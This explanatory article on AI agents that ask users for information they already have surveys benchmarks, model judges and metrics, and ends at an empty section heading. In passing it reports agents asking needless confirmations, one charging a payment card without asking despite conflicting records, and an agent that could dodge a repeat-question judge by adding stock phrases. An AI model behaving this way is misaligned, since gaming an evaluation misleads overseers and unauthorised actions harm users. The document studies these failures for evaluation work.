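# Redundant questions: when AI agents ask for information they already have

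## What a redundant question is and what it costs

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks for someone. It reads files, operates other software and decides what to do next, often for many steps in a row. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that people delegate such tasks in short, loose instructions, which leave the agent to decide much of how to do the work. Many agents can therefore ask the user questions. Some of these questions are redundant because the agent asks for a detail that is already in its instructions, a file it received or an earlier message.

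*EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026), a set of test tasks for personal agents, reports a simple case in which an agent running on the model Kimi K3 had to order gift sets for delivery to four addresses. Its materials held several versions of people's addresses, but the task file specified which one to use for one recipient: "Grant's confirmed destination for this purchase is G ADDR2." The agent still asked the user, "Which one is Grant's confirmed home address for this delivery?" It passed the task, but the log shows that it made one request for information when the task needed none.

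The agent's context is everything it has received or can open when it asks: the prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, supplied files, and the results of its tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or places an order. The agent usually asks the user through a tool as well, called ask_user in EA-Bench. It writes its question into the call, the software passes the question on, and the reply enters the context like any other result. Every question therefore appears in the log alongside whatever the agent had read by then.

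### Five kinds of question

A *redundant question* is one that an agent asks even though the context already states the answer clearly and the agent has no new reason to doubt it. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), a study of questions about software bug reports, gives an example in which the report states that the build fails with exit code 1, and the model asks what exit code the build returns. Kimi K3's question would have been fair if a later e-mail had given a different address for Grant, because the model would then have had a reason to doubt the first address.

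An *inferable question* has an answer that the context does not state but that the agent could work out or look up with its own tools. Suppose a prompt asks for a payroll sheet made from "the attendance file" and the agent asks which file that is. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing details from long tasks, classes a missing input file as discoverable because the agent could list the folder. The question is inferable if the folder holds only one attendance file. But if it holds one for April and one for May, and nothing else shows which month is meant, the agent has to ask.

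A *confirmation question* restates something known and asks the user to approve it, usually before an action. For example, an agent that finds the price of a shirt has gone up may ask whether it should still buy it. The agent knows the price but doesn't have the user's consent to pay it. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, treats such a check as required when the cost of an action has risen sharply or the user has asked for a check. Other confirmation questions ask for approval the user has already given, and it takes some care to tell the two kinds apart.

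A *necessary question* asks for information that the task requires but the context doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues give the example of a request to "return the shirt I bought last week" when the order history shows several shirts from that week. A question can also become necessary partway through a task. If the user wants to exchange the shirt for a larger size that is out of stock, only the user can choose between another size and a refund.

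The fifth kind of question is *unanswerable by the user*. Vijayvargiya and colleagues cite a model that asked someone reporting a bug for the internal execution order of the middleware stack, the layers of software that handle a request before the main program does. Knowing the order might well help with the repair, but a typical user cannot see it. A redundant question is different because the user can easily answer it and has already done so. Testing whether the user could answer therefore won't identify redundant questions.

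Researchers don't use these terms uniformly, so comparing rates across studies requires comparing the definitions first. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call a question redundant when the information already appears in the bug report. Pu and colleagues call a question "unnecessary" when it asks about something clearly stated in the task, and use "redundant" mainly for questions the agent has already asked.

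### How researchers test and train agents that ask

To test whether an agent asks at the right moment, researchers need to know exactly what information a task is missing. They usually make an *underspecified task* by removing something from a complete one. One LHAW task originally told the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The altered version still names both files and the columns of the output sheet but no longer mentions the calculation, so a good agent should ask what to calculate. Researchers can also blur a detail instead of deleting it, for example by changing an exact colour code to "an appropriate color". Or they can leave the prompt vague and change the surroundings, as Chen and colleagues do when they add more shirts to the order history. The original task serves as the *complete-information condition*, in which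 no question is necessary because nothing needed is missing. Kimi K3 asked about Grant's address in this condition.

A *simulated user*, which is a second language model, answers the agent's questions during such a test. It has the complete description and is instructed to reveal only what the agent asks for. In AppWorld-UL, it works from a list of prepared questions and answers. If it judges that the agent's question matches an entry, it gives the answer in natural wording. Otherwise, it deflects with a phrase such as "Please decide it yourself". Chen and colleagues checked 312 of its replies by hand and found four wrong. A simulated user makes tests cheap and repeatable, but it doesn't show how a person can be interrupted from other work or lose patience when asked questions.

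Because there may be thousands of questions to check for redundancy, researchers often use a *model judge*, a language model that labels or scores another model's output by written criteria. In the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the judge receives both the shortened bug report and the full one. A question counts as redundant if the shortened report already contains the requested information, answerable if only the full report does, and unanswerable if neither does. The labels may be inconsistent. For one bug report about stray spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 Nano asked for a minimal snippet that reproduced the fault and got the label "redundant", while another model asked for a reproducible example of the same fault and got "answerable". The published wording is abridged, however, so the full questions may have differed more than they seem to.

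*Supervised fine-tuning* is one of two kinds of training that recur in this field. Developers train an existing model further to imitate examples of the output they want. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used 3,000 examples, each pairing a shortened bug report with questions about what it left out.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on scores instead of example answers. The model makes several attempts at the same task, a program or a model judge scores each one, and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely. Suppose a model writes four sets of questions about one bug report and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Training then raises the probability of the two sets above the average of 0.5 and lowers that of the two below, with the strongest push at the extremes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method in *Asking What Matters*, follows this scheme. In its standard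 form, it subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. The model learns whatever raises its score, whether or not the designers of the score intended it.

### What a question costs

In an ordinary chat, a question is little trouble because the user is present and expects to reply. Pu and colleagues consider tasks of dozens to hundreds of actions, during which the user has normally turned to something else. They describe three harms from asking questions during such tasks. A question interrupts the user, who has to leave other work, recall the task and think. It also delays the task, because the agent stops working until the user replies. Finally, people who receive too many questions lose confidence in the agent. Pu and colleagues argue that these harms exist but do not measure them, and they leave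 the problem of how to value the user's time to later work.

They conclude from these costs that the agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of getting it, and otherwise carry on alone. A redundant question always fails this test for an agent that uses its context properly, because the answer adds nothing. An agent that has overlooked the line about Grant does learn something from the reply, so asking is better than sending a parcel to the wrong house, although rereading the file would have been better than either.

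Some questions also take more work to answer than others. Picking an address takes a moment. In the case of the PDF with stray spaces, GPT-5 Nano asked in one question for the exact build procedure, the commands, the intermediate files and any custom scripts, all of which the user could have provided, given enough time.

Another argument against needless questions is that people who receive many of them may stop reading the important ones. The evidence for this comes from hospitals and clinics, where software has interrupted staff with alerts for decades. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a given reminder dropped by 30% for each additional reminder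 per patient visit, and by 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians respond less to a reminder over time, and found no such decline for six newly introduced reminders. This suggests that the problem is the number of uninformative messages more than habituation. But the study is observational, so we can't conclude from it that the repeats caused the refusals. Clinicians may also have read the reminders they refused, and some of the refusals will have been correct.

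Two reviews from 2026 describe a similar pattern. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers studies in which staff who faced many false or useless alarms began to ignore alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient's decline. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British nurses in which those with more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those with fewer than 10. That study relies partly on self-reports and took its measurements at a single point in time.

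All of this supports the argument about AI agents only by analogy. The benchmarks described above cannot test it, because a simulated user gives the twentieth question the same attention as the first. The analogy is also imperfect, because a clinician can dismiss a reminder with a click and go on working, whereas an agent's question may hold up the task until someone replies. A tired user might answer without reading properly, and a careless "yes" to a question about a payment could do more harm than not answering.

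### Two errors that pull against each other

An agent can go wrong by asking for what it knows or by guessing what it does not know.

| | The agent asks | The agent goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The context states the answer | Redundant question | Correct use of the context |
| The task needs the answer and the context lacks it | Necessary question | Guess |

The rate of completed tasks may not reflect either redundant questions or guesses at missing values. Kimi K3 passed even though it asked a redundant question, and an agent that guesses a missing value will also pass whenever the guess is right. A wrong guess can do much more harm than a redundant question, which takes a moment of the user's time.

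In the cases that Xu and colleagues describe, the same models ask too much in some tasks and too little in others, so the two faults are not opposite ends of a single scale. In a calendar task, the model HY4 asked whether to send update notifications for rescheduled meetings, although the supplied document included an instruction to send them. In a shopping task with conflicting information about which payment card to use, HY4 picked one, charged it without asking and failed the check on the order. OpenAI's Astra asked whether a credit on a bill was still pending when the file listed it as effective. In another task, it wrongly decided, without asking, that a pending revision of some figures should not count. Both models completed the shopping and revision tasks when the information was complete. An instruction to ask fewer questions might have stopped HY4's message about notifications, but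 it would have given the model no reason to ask about the card.

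## Checking whether the context already answers a question

The *context answerability check* identifies redundant questions by testing whether a reader could answer them using only the context the agent had when it asked. A person can do this by hand for a few dozen questions. When a model judge does it, the result depends on what we give the judge and how we tell it to handle doubtful cases.

### The steps of the check

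The check starts by saving a copy of the context as it stood when the agent asked. The log of a finished task also contains the user's reply and everything the agent read later, so a judge that receives the whole log will find an answer to almost every question the user answered. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI doctors in simulated online consultations, guards against this mistake by letting its judge use only facts from turns before the advice when it looks for advice that clashes with a patient's circumstances. The saved copy should also record which files the agent had opened and which it could have opened but hadn't, because whether the question counts as redundant may depend on this.

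The next step is to split the question into parts that each ask for one fact. Suppose Kimi K3 had asked, "Which is Grant's confirmed address, and should the parcel include a gift note?" The task file settles the address, but if it doesn't mention a gift note, any single label for the whole message would be partly wrong. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains a model to verify claims by breaking them into questions, and one of its judge prompts is a checklist that helps with splitting. It tests whether the text is a question, asks about exactly one thing, avoids joining separate points with words like "and", has a short factual answer, and refers to something specific in the claim. A question that fails the second or third test needs splitting again.

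The judge then searches the frozen context for each fact, and a passage that only shares the fact's topic does not count as a match. In one consultation that Zhu and colleagues print in full, the AI doctor asks a patient with a white patch on the tongue whether it is bleeding or hard and whether there is a lump in the neck. The patient answers no to all three. Later the doctor asks whether the patch burns or stings. This question is new, even though it concerns the same patch, because the patient had not mentioned pain. The judge should also keep searching after the first match, because another passage may correct or contradict it.

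If the judge finds an answer, it must quote the passage and give its location. A simple program can then confirm that those words occur in the frozen context. Without this requirement, a judge may supply the answer from general knowledge or a plausible guess. When checking a question about a project's Python version, for instance, it might answer with the version most projects use. Zhu and colleagues similarly require a judge that reports a missing or mistaken tool call to cite an event from the log. Quotations also let a person review a label much faster.

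The agent may have had a good reason to ask even when a passage in its context matches the question. The judge therefore checks whether any of the exceptions apply, such as new information that casts doubt on the old answer, before labeling each fact. It should store the quoted passage and any exception with the label, so that someone who prefers a different rule can relabel the questions without repeating the search.

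### A judge that compares two versions of a task

In *Asking What Matters*, GPT-5 judges each question by returning two true-or-false values, one for the full bug report and one for the shortened report. These values determine which of the three labels introduced earlier the question gets.

| Can the full report answer it? | Can the shortened report answer it? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Answerable |
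| No | No | Unanswerable |
| Yes | Yes | Redundant |
| No | Yes | None defined |

Both comparisons are necessary to identify a good question. A question that the full report answers may still be redundant, and one that the shortened report doesn't answer may still be beyond the user's knowledge.

The last combination should never occur if shortening a report only removes information. But the language model that shortens the reports also rewrites them and may add something. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' worked example, about the astronomy library astropy, the rewritten report includes effects on type checks that are not in the original. If this combination occurs often in a test, the two versions probably differ in more than the intended omissions.

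These labels don't exactly match the five kinds of question described earlier. "Answerable" means the question asks for something the shortening removed, but the task may not need it. The team uses a separate prompt to judge relevance. "Unanswerable" also covers vague requests such as "provide more details", which the judge must mark as false for both reports. Inferable questions have no label, because the judge reads only the two reports, not the program's code, where the agent might find the answer.

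The method also requires a full version of the task, which usually exists only when researchers have built the test themselves. With logs from real use, we can still find redundant questions by checking each question against the context, but we have no full version to check which of the remaining questions the user could have answered.

For training, Vijayvargiya and colleagues use a slower, two-pass method. In the first pass, the model Qwen3 32B receives only the shortened report and tries to answer each question from it, or writes "I don't know". In the second, it reviews the questions it answered and decides whether each was redundant or legitimately asked for details missing from the report. A person can compare the written answers from the first pass with the report. These answers could still be guesses, so it would be safer to require a quotation as well.

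### Eleven questions about one bug report

The report about stray spaces in a PDF (sphinx-10435) shows how the three labels work. Sphinx is a program that turns text files into documentation. The shortened report describes the unexpected spaces but leaves out the error context, the steps to reproduce the fault and the details of the user's software. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 and CLARITI wrote questions about it. CLARITI is a small model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained for this purpose. The table paraphrases the models' questions, which were published in abridged form.

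| Model | What the question asks for | Published label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, 1 | Exact software versions; any custom settings | Answerable |
| GPT-5 Nano, 2 | A minimal snippet that reproduces the fault; whether the spaces occur without surrounding text | Redundant |
| GPT-5 Nano, 3 | The full procedure for building the PDF, with commands and scripts | Answerable |
| GPT-5 Nano, 4 | Whether the fault affects other languages and code blocks; whether it appears in HTML output | Unanswerable |
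| GPT-5, 1 | Software versions, operating system and build command | Answerable |
| GPT-5, 2 | How the user defined the code style; the configuration file and a snippet | Answerable |
| GPT-5, 3 | A minimal project and the intermediate .tex file; whether the spaces there are explicit or added by the typesetting program | Unanswerable |
| GPT-5, 4 | When the fault began; which versions did not have it | Answerable |
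| CLARITI, 1 | Screenshots of correct and incorrect output | Answerable |
| CLARITI, 2 | A reproducible example with highlighted Python code | Answerable |
| CLARITI, 3 | Relevant software versions | Answerable |

All three models ask for versions, which the shortened report lacks, and each of these questions is labeled "answerable". Only CLARITI's question asks for versions alone. GPT-5 Nano also asks for custom settings and GPT-5 also asks for the build command, so we can't tell from the label whether the full report answers every part. The same is true of GPT-5 Nano's third question, which combines several details of the build, and GPT-5's last question, which asks for a date and a list of versions.

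The labels for requests for an example are harder to explain. GPT-5 Nano's second question, which asks for a snippet, is labeled "redundant", but GPT-5's second and CLARITI's second also ask for a snippet and are labeled "answerable". GPT-5's third question, which asks for a minimal project, is labeled "unanswerable". Compound questions may explain much of the difference. The shortened report might already show whether the spaces occur without surrounding text, which would make half of GPT-5 Nano's question redundant. The full report might contain a snippet but no .tex file, which would make half of GPT-5's third question answerable. If each requested fact had its own label, the request for a snippet should receive the same label each time.

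GPT-5 Nano's fourth question, whether the spaces also appear in HTML, is labeled "unanswerable" only because the full report doesn't contain the answer. A user could probably find out by building the page and looking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the full report is a stand-in for the user, who may know more or less than it contains. The label fits GPT-5's third question better, because few people who report a bug would know how the typesetting program produces its spaces.

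CLARITI's first question, about screenshots, asks for direct evidence of the fault, which the shortened report lacks. All three of CLARITI's questions are answerable. Of the eleven questions, only GPT-5 Nano's second is redundant. The redundancy rate is therefore 9%, but it depends on one doubtful label.

The paper's commentary doesn't always match its labels. It describes GPT-5 Nano's questions about Sphinx as individually answerable, although one is labeled "redundant" and another "unanswerable". For a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, it says GPT-5 Nano asked only redundant questions, but the table lists two redundant questions and one unanswerable one. A quotation stored with each label would let readers resolve such differences.

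### When asking again is justified

Zhu and colleagues give precise criteria for a repeated question. They first break the consultation into single pairs of question and answer. The judge then counts a question as a repeat only if all of the following hold:

- The doctor asks about a specific fact.
- The user clearly answered the same point in an earlier turn, with a definite value or a plain yes or no.
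- The second question comes in a later turn than that answer.
- The user has provided no new information that could have changed the fact, and the doctor gives no reason for asking again.

If a patient says in the second turn that they have no allergies and the doctor asks about allergies in the fifth, the doctor's question is a repeat. The doctor could fairly ask again if the patient's first answer had been unclear, such as "I don't think so, but I'd have to check", or if the patient had mentioned in the fourth turn that a new tablet caused a rash. Two versions of one question in the same message don't normally count as repeats, since the patient hasn't yet had a chance to answer.

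The exception for a stated reason is broad. The examples in the judge's instructions include "let me confirm again" and "for safety's sake", which could introduce almost any question. An agent could avoid the label by adding one of these phrases every time, and the patient would still have to repeat the answer. When counting redundant questions, it is better to accept a reason only if something in the context supports it, such as a changed symptom or two records that disagree.

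The second criterion also needs a small change for agents that work with files. It refers to an answer the user gave in an earlier turn, which suits conversations. In the case of Grant's address, the relevant passage was in a task file, and the user had never been asked. The criterion should therefore accept any clear statement that was in the context before the agent asked its question.

In spoken conversations, an agent has another good reason to ask again: it may not have received the answer correctly. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents in simulated calls to companies. One of its measures, Conversation Progression, uses a model judge to check whether the agent avoids repetition, retains information from earlier turns and moves towards a solution. The judge can do this fairly only if it has access to what the agent heard.

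Many of these agents use one program to transcribe the caller's speech, a language model to read the transcript and write a reply, and a third program to speak the reply. The judge checks these agents' questions against the transcript that the language model read. If the caller gave the right booking code but the transcript has a wrong letter, the language model never received the correct code, so it is justified in asking for it again after the booking search fails. For agents that process the audio directly, the judge checks questions against what the caller meant to say, because understanding speech is part of the model's job.

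Transcription errors are common enough to affect a count of redundant questions. Bogavelli and colleagues measured how accurately speech-to-text programs transcribed key details such as names, dates and codes. One program was nearly perfect, but the others got only 59% to 78% of them right. If a judge worked from what the callers said, it would blame the language model for many questions that a transcription error had made necessary. Likewise, if a file failed to upload or a scan is unreadable, the judge shouldn't use its contents, because they never reached the agent.

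### Hard cases

Some questions pass one part of the check and fail another, and a judge needs a rule for them in advance.

**Partial answers.** Later in the consultation about the tongue, the patient recalls three findings from a biopsy report but doesn't have it at hand. The doctor asks to see the original. The patient's account is clear but omits the final diagnosis, whether the cells showed precancerous changes, and whether the sample came from this patch. The doctor needs those details, so the request is necessary. It would be redundant if the doctor needed only the three findings.

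By this rule, one of the published labels for the matplotlib bug may be wrong. GPT-5 Nano asked whether the user had tried combinations other than the plotting orders already tested, and what happened. The judge labeled this question redundant. The abridged question excludes the orders already in the report, so the label is right only if the shortened report also covers those other combinations.

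**Conflicting statements.** When two passages give different values, asking which is correct is redundant only if the context already shows it. One of the simulated callers in EVA-Bench is forgetful and corrects mistakes aloud, for example by giving a code as "A E 2 B" and then changing it to "A F 2 B". The correction shows which code is right, so asking for it again would be redundant if the transcript is accurate. Asking for Grant's address would also be redundant, because the task file showed which address was correct. If nothing favours either value, as when two records name different payment cards, the question is necessary, and a judge that stops at the first match will wrongly label it redundant.

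**Facts in an unopened file.** A file the user supplied is part of the context even if the agent never opened it, so a question that the file clearly answers is redundant. Zhu and colleagues use a narrower rule. Their judges never see documents the doctor hasn't opened, so a question about those documents can't count as a repeat. They count failing to open a relevant document as an error in tool use instead. Their rule isolates what an agent does with information it has read. The wider rule is closer to the user's experience, since the user has already provided the answer. Both counts are easy to report if the frozen context shows which files were open. If no supplied file contains the answer but the agent could find it by searching a mailbox, the question is inferable.

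A value in the context can be clear but out of date, so it helps to treat the time as part of the fact. A patient's temperature from yesterday doesn't answer a question about their temperature today. If only the patient can measure it and the treatment depends on it, the question is necessary. If the agent wants to know whether a price has changed since it last looked, it can check the shop, so the question is inferable. If the user gave a home address last week and nothing suggests they have moved, asking for it again is redundant.

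The criterion that the user must have provided new information works well for a consultation in one sitting, but an agent that runs for days will need to ask about things that change on their own. Records can also become outdated during a conversation. In TeleMedBench, the form the patient fills in before the visit doesn't change when the patient reveals something new, so a judge could quote an entry the patient has since corrected.

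An agent about to do something irreversible, such as sending money, might ask, "Shall I transfer £400 to Anna now?" The context already contains the amount and the recipient, but the agent is asking for confirmation. If the user hasn't yet approved the transfer, the question isn't redundant. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the correct end state and still be at fault because it skipped a required confirmation.

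Asking for approval is redundant if the context already contains clear approval, as with HY4's question about update notifications. The exceptions are when the approval no longer covers the action, for example because the amount has changed, or when the agent's own rules require it to ask immediately before acting. In those cases, the judge should quote the change or the rule.

### How the wording of the instructions changes the count

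Two judges can report very different rates for the same questions and contexts, because "the context answers the question" can be interpreted in different ways. The answerability prompt by Roy Dipta and colleagues is unusually explicit. It gives the judge a document and a question and asks for a 1 if the document states the answer or if the answer follows directly from stated facts. The score is 0 if the document omits the subject, mentions it without the necessary detail, or answers the question only with outside knowledge. Partial answers and cases in which the judge is unsure also score 0.

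Suppose an agent asks 100 questions. The context fully states the answers to 10 of them, and the answers to another 6 follow directly from other facts in it. It gives part of the answer to each of 8 more and contains nothing relevant to 71. The judge is unsure about the remaining 5.

| Rule for counting a question as redundant | Redundant questions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The context fully states the answer | 10 |
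| The prompt by Roy Dipta and colleagues | 16 |
| As above, plus partial answers and unsure cases | 29 |

The agent's behaviour is identical in each row, but the rate almost triples.

The prompt also serves a different purpose in its original setting. Roy Dipta and colleagues want questions that the document can answer, because their model uses them to verify a claim against it. A 1 counts in the question's favour, and scoring doubtful cases as 0 prevents the model from getting credit for them. In a redundancy check, a 1 marks the question as redundant, so scoring doubtful cases as 0 tends to make the count of redundant questions too low. Allowing direct inference has the opposite effect, since it adds some questions with inferable answers to the count.

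The judge prompt for the three labels instructs GPT-5 to check whether each report can answer the question, and it gives special instructions only for vague requests. It has no rule for partial answers, so GPT-5 has to decide how to label a compound question when the shortened report answers only part of it. The two-pass method for training does instruct the judge to consider the unanswered part, so the two methods by Vijayvargiya and colleagues could label the same question differently.

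A safer method is for the judge to record whether the answer is fully stated, inferred, partly stated, absent or unclear, and for researchers to apply the rule for redundancy afterwards. They can then recalculate the redundancy rate to match another study's definition.

Specific criteria also work better than general ratings. When Roy Dipta and colleagues asked a judge how relevant each question was to a claim, it gave nearly all of them about 0.9, including some that were only loosely connected. They found their checklist for single-fact questions more robust than a score from 0 to 10.

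### Comparing the judge with human labels

Researchers should compare the judge's labels with people's before relying on it, because even clear instructions don't guarantee correct labels. At least two people should independently label the same sample of questions, using the judge's criteria and the same frozen contexts. Their level of agreement shows how clear the criteria are. The sample should include plenty of both flagged and unflagged questions, because a purely random sample may contain too few redundant questions to study.

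The share of matching labels is a poor measure when one label is rare. If 5% of questions are redundant, a judge that never uses the label will still agree with a perfect human labeller 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

For the judge that never flags anything, both values are 0.95 and kappa is 0. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

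Bogavelli and colleagues describe a thorough way to develop a judge. They defined each measure, wrote a prompt, and generated test conversations. Several models labeled the conversations, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. The team used those disagreements to revise the prompt and chose the judge model that best matched the final labels. They then compared its scores with those of two human linguists.

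For Conversation Progression, which includes repeated questions, the judge and the linguists scored conversations on a three-point scale. Kappa, calculated with partial credit for near misses, was 0.845 between the judge and the linguists and 0.769 among the linguists. When the scores were reduced to pass or fail, these values fell to 0.664 and 0.553. So the judge agreed with the linguists about as well as they agreed with each other, but the linguists often disagreed about which conversations were acceptable. The measure also covers stalling and backtracking, so these figures don't show how well the judge recognises redundant questions in particular.

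There is less evidence for the three-way judge. Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked by hand that 50 rewritten bug reports omitted the right information. This supports the test material but doesn't show that the judge labeled the questions correctly, and they acknowledge that its labels may differ from human judgment.

A judge should also label the same question the same way each time. Zhu and colleagues scored fixed sets of consultations three times. For the model Gemini-4-Argon, the share of consultations without a repeated question averaged 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The judge gave the same verdict all three times in 93.8% of consultations.

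Most of that agreement concerns consultations in which the judge found no fault. The judge flagged an average of 3.6% of consultations per run, and 6.2% changed verdict at least once across the three runs. Each consultation that changed verdict was flagged in at least one run, so together they account for at least 2.1 of the 3.6 percentage points. At most about 1.5% of consultations were therefore flagged every time, less than half of those flagged in a typical run. The overall rate is stable, but a single flag is weak evidence about a particular consultation, so a person should check the quoted passages before using individual cases to correct an agent.

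### Why long contexts lead to undercounting

To call a question redundant, the judge has to find the passage that answers it. If it misses the passage, the question appears to ask for missing information. This is more likely in a long context, and the error usually favours the agent. If the three-way judge misses a fact only in the shortened report, it labels a redundant question "answerable", which looks like a success.

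The size of the error depends on two properties of the judge. Let *p* be the true share of redundant questions, *r* the share of those that the judge finds, and *f* the share of other questions that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then:

measured rate = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose an agent works with short contexts and 10% of its questions are redundant. If the judge finds 90% of the redundant questions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will report a rate of 9.9%. A second agent works with much longer files, where the judge finds only 60% of the redundant questions and still wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 12% of that agent's questions are redundant, the judge will report about 8.1%, so the second agent will appear to ask a smaller share of redundant questions than the first when it actually asks a larger one.

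Researchers can estimate *r* by planting questions with known answers. They choose a line from a real context, write a question that it answers, and see whether the judge quotes the line. Repeating this with contexts of different lengths, and with lines near the beginning, middle and end, shows where the judge starts to fail. To estimate *f*, they need questions that people have confirmed the context doesn't answer. They can then solve the equation for the true rate:

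*p* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This correction assumes that the judge finds real answers as easily as planted ones, which may be too optimistic. An agent that asks a redundant question has often missed the passage with the answer, perhaps because it was in an odd place or used different words. A judge built on the same model might miss it for the same reason, so it is worth using a judge from another model family and having people search some of the full contexts for answers the judge missed.

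## Counting redundant questions and comparing agents

Once every question has a label, researchers can calculate how often an agent asks redundant ones. Some divide the number of redundant questions by the total number of questions, while others divide it by the number of attempts at a task or the number of attempts in which the agent asked anything. An agent can do well on one of these rates and badly on another.

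### Choosing a denominator

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had seven models operate a simulated iPhone for an invented user. The 130 tasks are deliberately vague, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". Each model receives a history of 3,051 of the user's past actions on the phone. The history shows which restaurant is the usual one, but only the user knows the time and the size of the party.

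A model judge splits each of the agent's messages into single requests. A request counts as needed if it is the agent's first request for a detail that only the user knows. *Precision* is the share of requests that were needed, and *recall* is the share of needed details that the agent requested. For two of the models, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
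|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76 | 17 |
| Needed requests | 50 | 12 |
| Unneeded requests | 26 | 5 |
| Unneeded share of requests | 34% | 29% |
| Unneeded requests per task | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Share of needed details requested | 44% | 11% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 48% | 30% |

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash have similar shares of unneeded requests, but Claude Opus 5 makes five times as many per task. Someone who hands over 50 such tasks a week would get about ten unneeded requests from Claude Opus 5 and two from Gemini 3.7 Flash. But Gemini 3.7 Flash makes fewer because it rarely asks anything, and it completes far fewer tasks.

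The rate per question shows how well an agent chooses its questions. An agent can lower this rate without sparing the user anything, simply by asking more questions that are needed. The rate per attempt is closer to what the user experiences. The two are related:

redundant questions per attempt = redundant share of questions × questions per attempt

The same relation holds for unneeded requests, giving 0.34 × 0.58 = 0.20 for Claude Opus 5. To compare a study that publishes only the share of questions with one that counts per attempt, readers also need to know how often the agents asked.

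Dividing by the number of attempts that contain a question causes a different problem, because it leaves out every attempt in which the agent asked nothing. Suppose agent A asks something in 10 of 100 attempts and agent B in 80 of 100. If 5 of A's attempts and 20 of B's include a redundant question, the rates are 50% for A and 25% for B, even though B asks redundant questions in four times as many attempts.

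Zhu and colleagues use another measure, the share of consultations in which the AI doctor repeats at least one question. This share rises with the number of questions per consultation, even if the agent chooses them equally well. If each question has an independent probability *q* of being redundant, the chance of at least one redundant question in *n* questions is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 1%, the chance is 5% for a consultation with 5 questions and 18% for one with 20. The measure therefore penalizes AI doctors that ask more questions, although Zhu and colleagues found that these models tended to make better clinical decisions. The 3.6% reported above for Gemini-4-Argon is also a share of consultations, so its rate per question is probably much lower.

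Chen and colleagues also measure recall and precision in AppWorld-UL. Ning and colleagues object that such tests give the agent no user history that would show whether a question was necessary. This only partly applies to AppWorld-UL, because an agent can look up past orders in its simulated apps.

### Testing agents when nothing is missing

The count of redundant questions is least ambiguous in the complete-information condition, because every request for a fact about the task is unneeded, so nobody has to decide which questions were worth asking. An agent also can't improve its score by adding good questions.

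Some of the unneeded requests will be for information the agent could have inferred, rather than information it already had. The context answerability check can separate these inferable requests from redundant ones. Confirmation questions need to be counted separately.

An agent that never asks anything gets a perfect score on this test, so researchers should also run the same tasks with a needed fact removed and record how often the agent asks for it. Xu and colleagues ran both versions in EA-Bench, which includes the case of Grant's address described earlier.

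Xu and colleagues started with 63 tasks adapted from three existing benchmarks. The 33 easy ones are mostly app and office work, such as splitting bills or rescheduling meetings. The 30 hard ones include building a four-sheet workbook from 3,930 IT service records, an asset inventory and project budgets. They then wrote altered versions that hide facts, add distracting material, introduce conflicting statements or combine these changes. An AI checker tested, among other things, whether an agent could still infer a hidden fact, and human experts rejected changes that real users would be unlikely to make. Of 792 candidates, 232 conditions remained, consisting of 63 complete tasks and 169 altered ones. Nine models attempted each condition once, for 2,088 attempts in total.

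### Facts requested minus facts needed

EA-Bench measures over-asking and under-asking with a single number, the information gap:

*E*ᵢ = *Q* − *I*ref

*Q* is the number of separate facts the agent requested from the user, and *I*ref is the smallest number of facts that would have determined the correct result. One message can request several facts, and each counts.

In the calendar task described earlier, two facts would have been enough, but HY4 requested four, so the gap is 4 − 2 = +2. In its second message, HY4 asked about the meetings' duration and the update notifications, although it already had both answers. GPT-6 Astra's question about the credit on a bill has a gap of 1 − 0 = +1, because no information was missing. An agent that needs one fact but guesses it instead of asking has a gap of 0 − 1 = −1.

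To find *I*ref, Xu and colleagues varied the unknown facts and checked whether the correct result changed. Suppose a user wants a meeting with a client only if nobody has contacted the client in two weeks, and the instructions don't say whether a recent call counts as contact or how long the meeting should be. If the call counts, there will be no meeting, so its length doesn't matter and *I*ref is 1. An agent can't know this before it asks. If it requests both facts in one message to spare the user a second interruption, its gap is +1, even though it behaved sensibly.

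The gap can also hide errors. An agent that asks for one fact it already has and guesses one it lacks has *Q* = 1 and *I*ref = 1, which gives a perfect gap of 0. Gaps of +1 and −1 from different attempts also cancel in the average. Xu and colleagues plot positive and negative gaps separately to avoid this, but that doesn't help when the two errors occur in the same attempt. In the complete-information condition, *I*ref is 0 and the gap equals *Q*, so errors can't cancel.

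### What the nine models did

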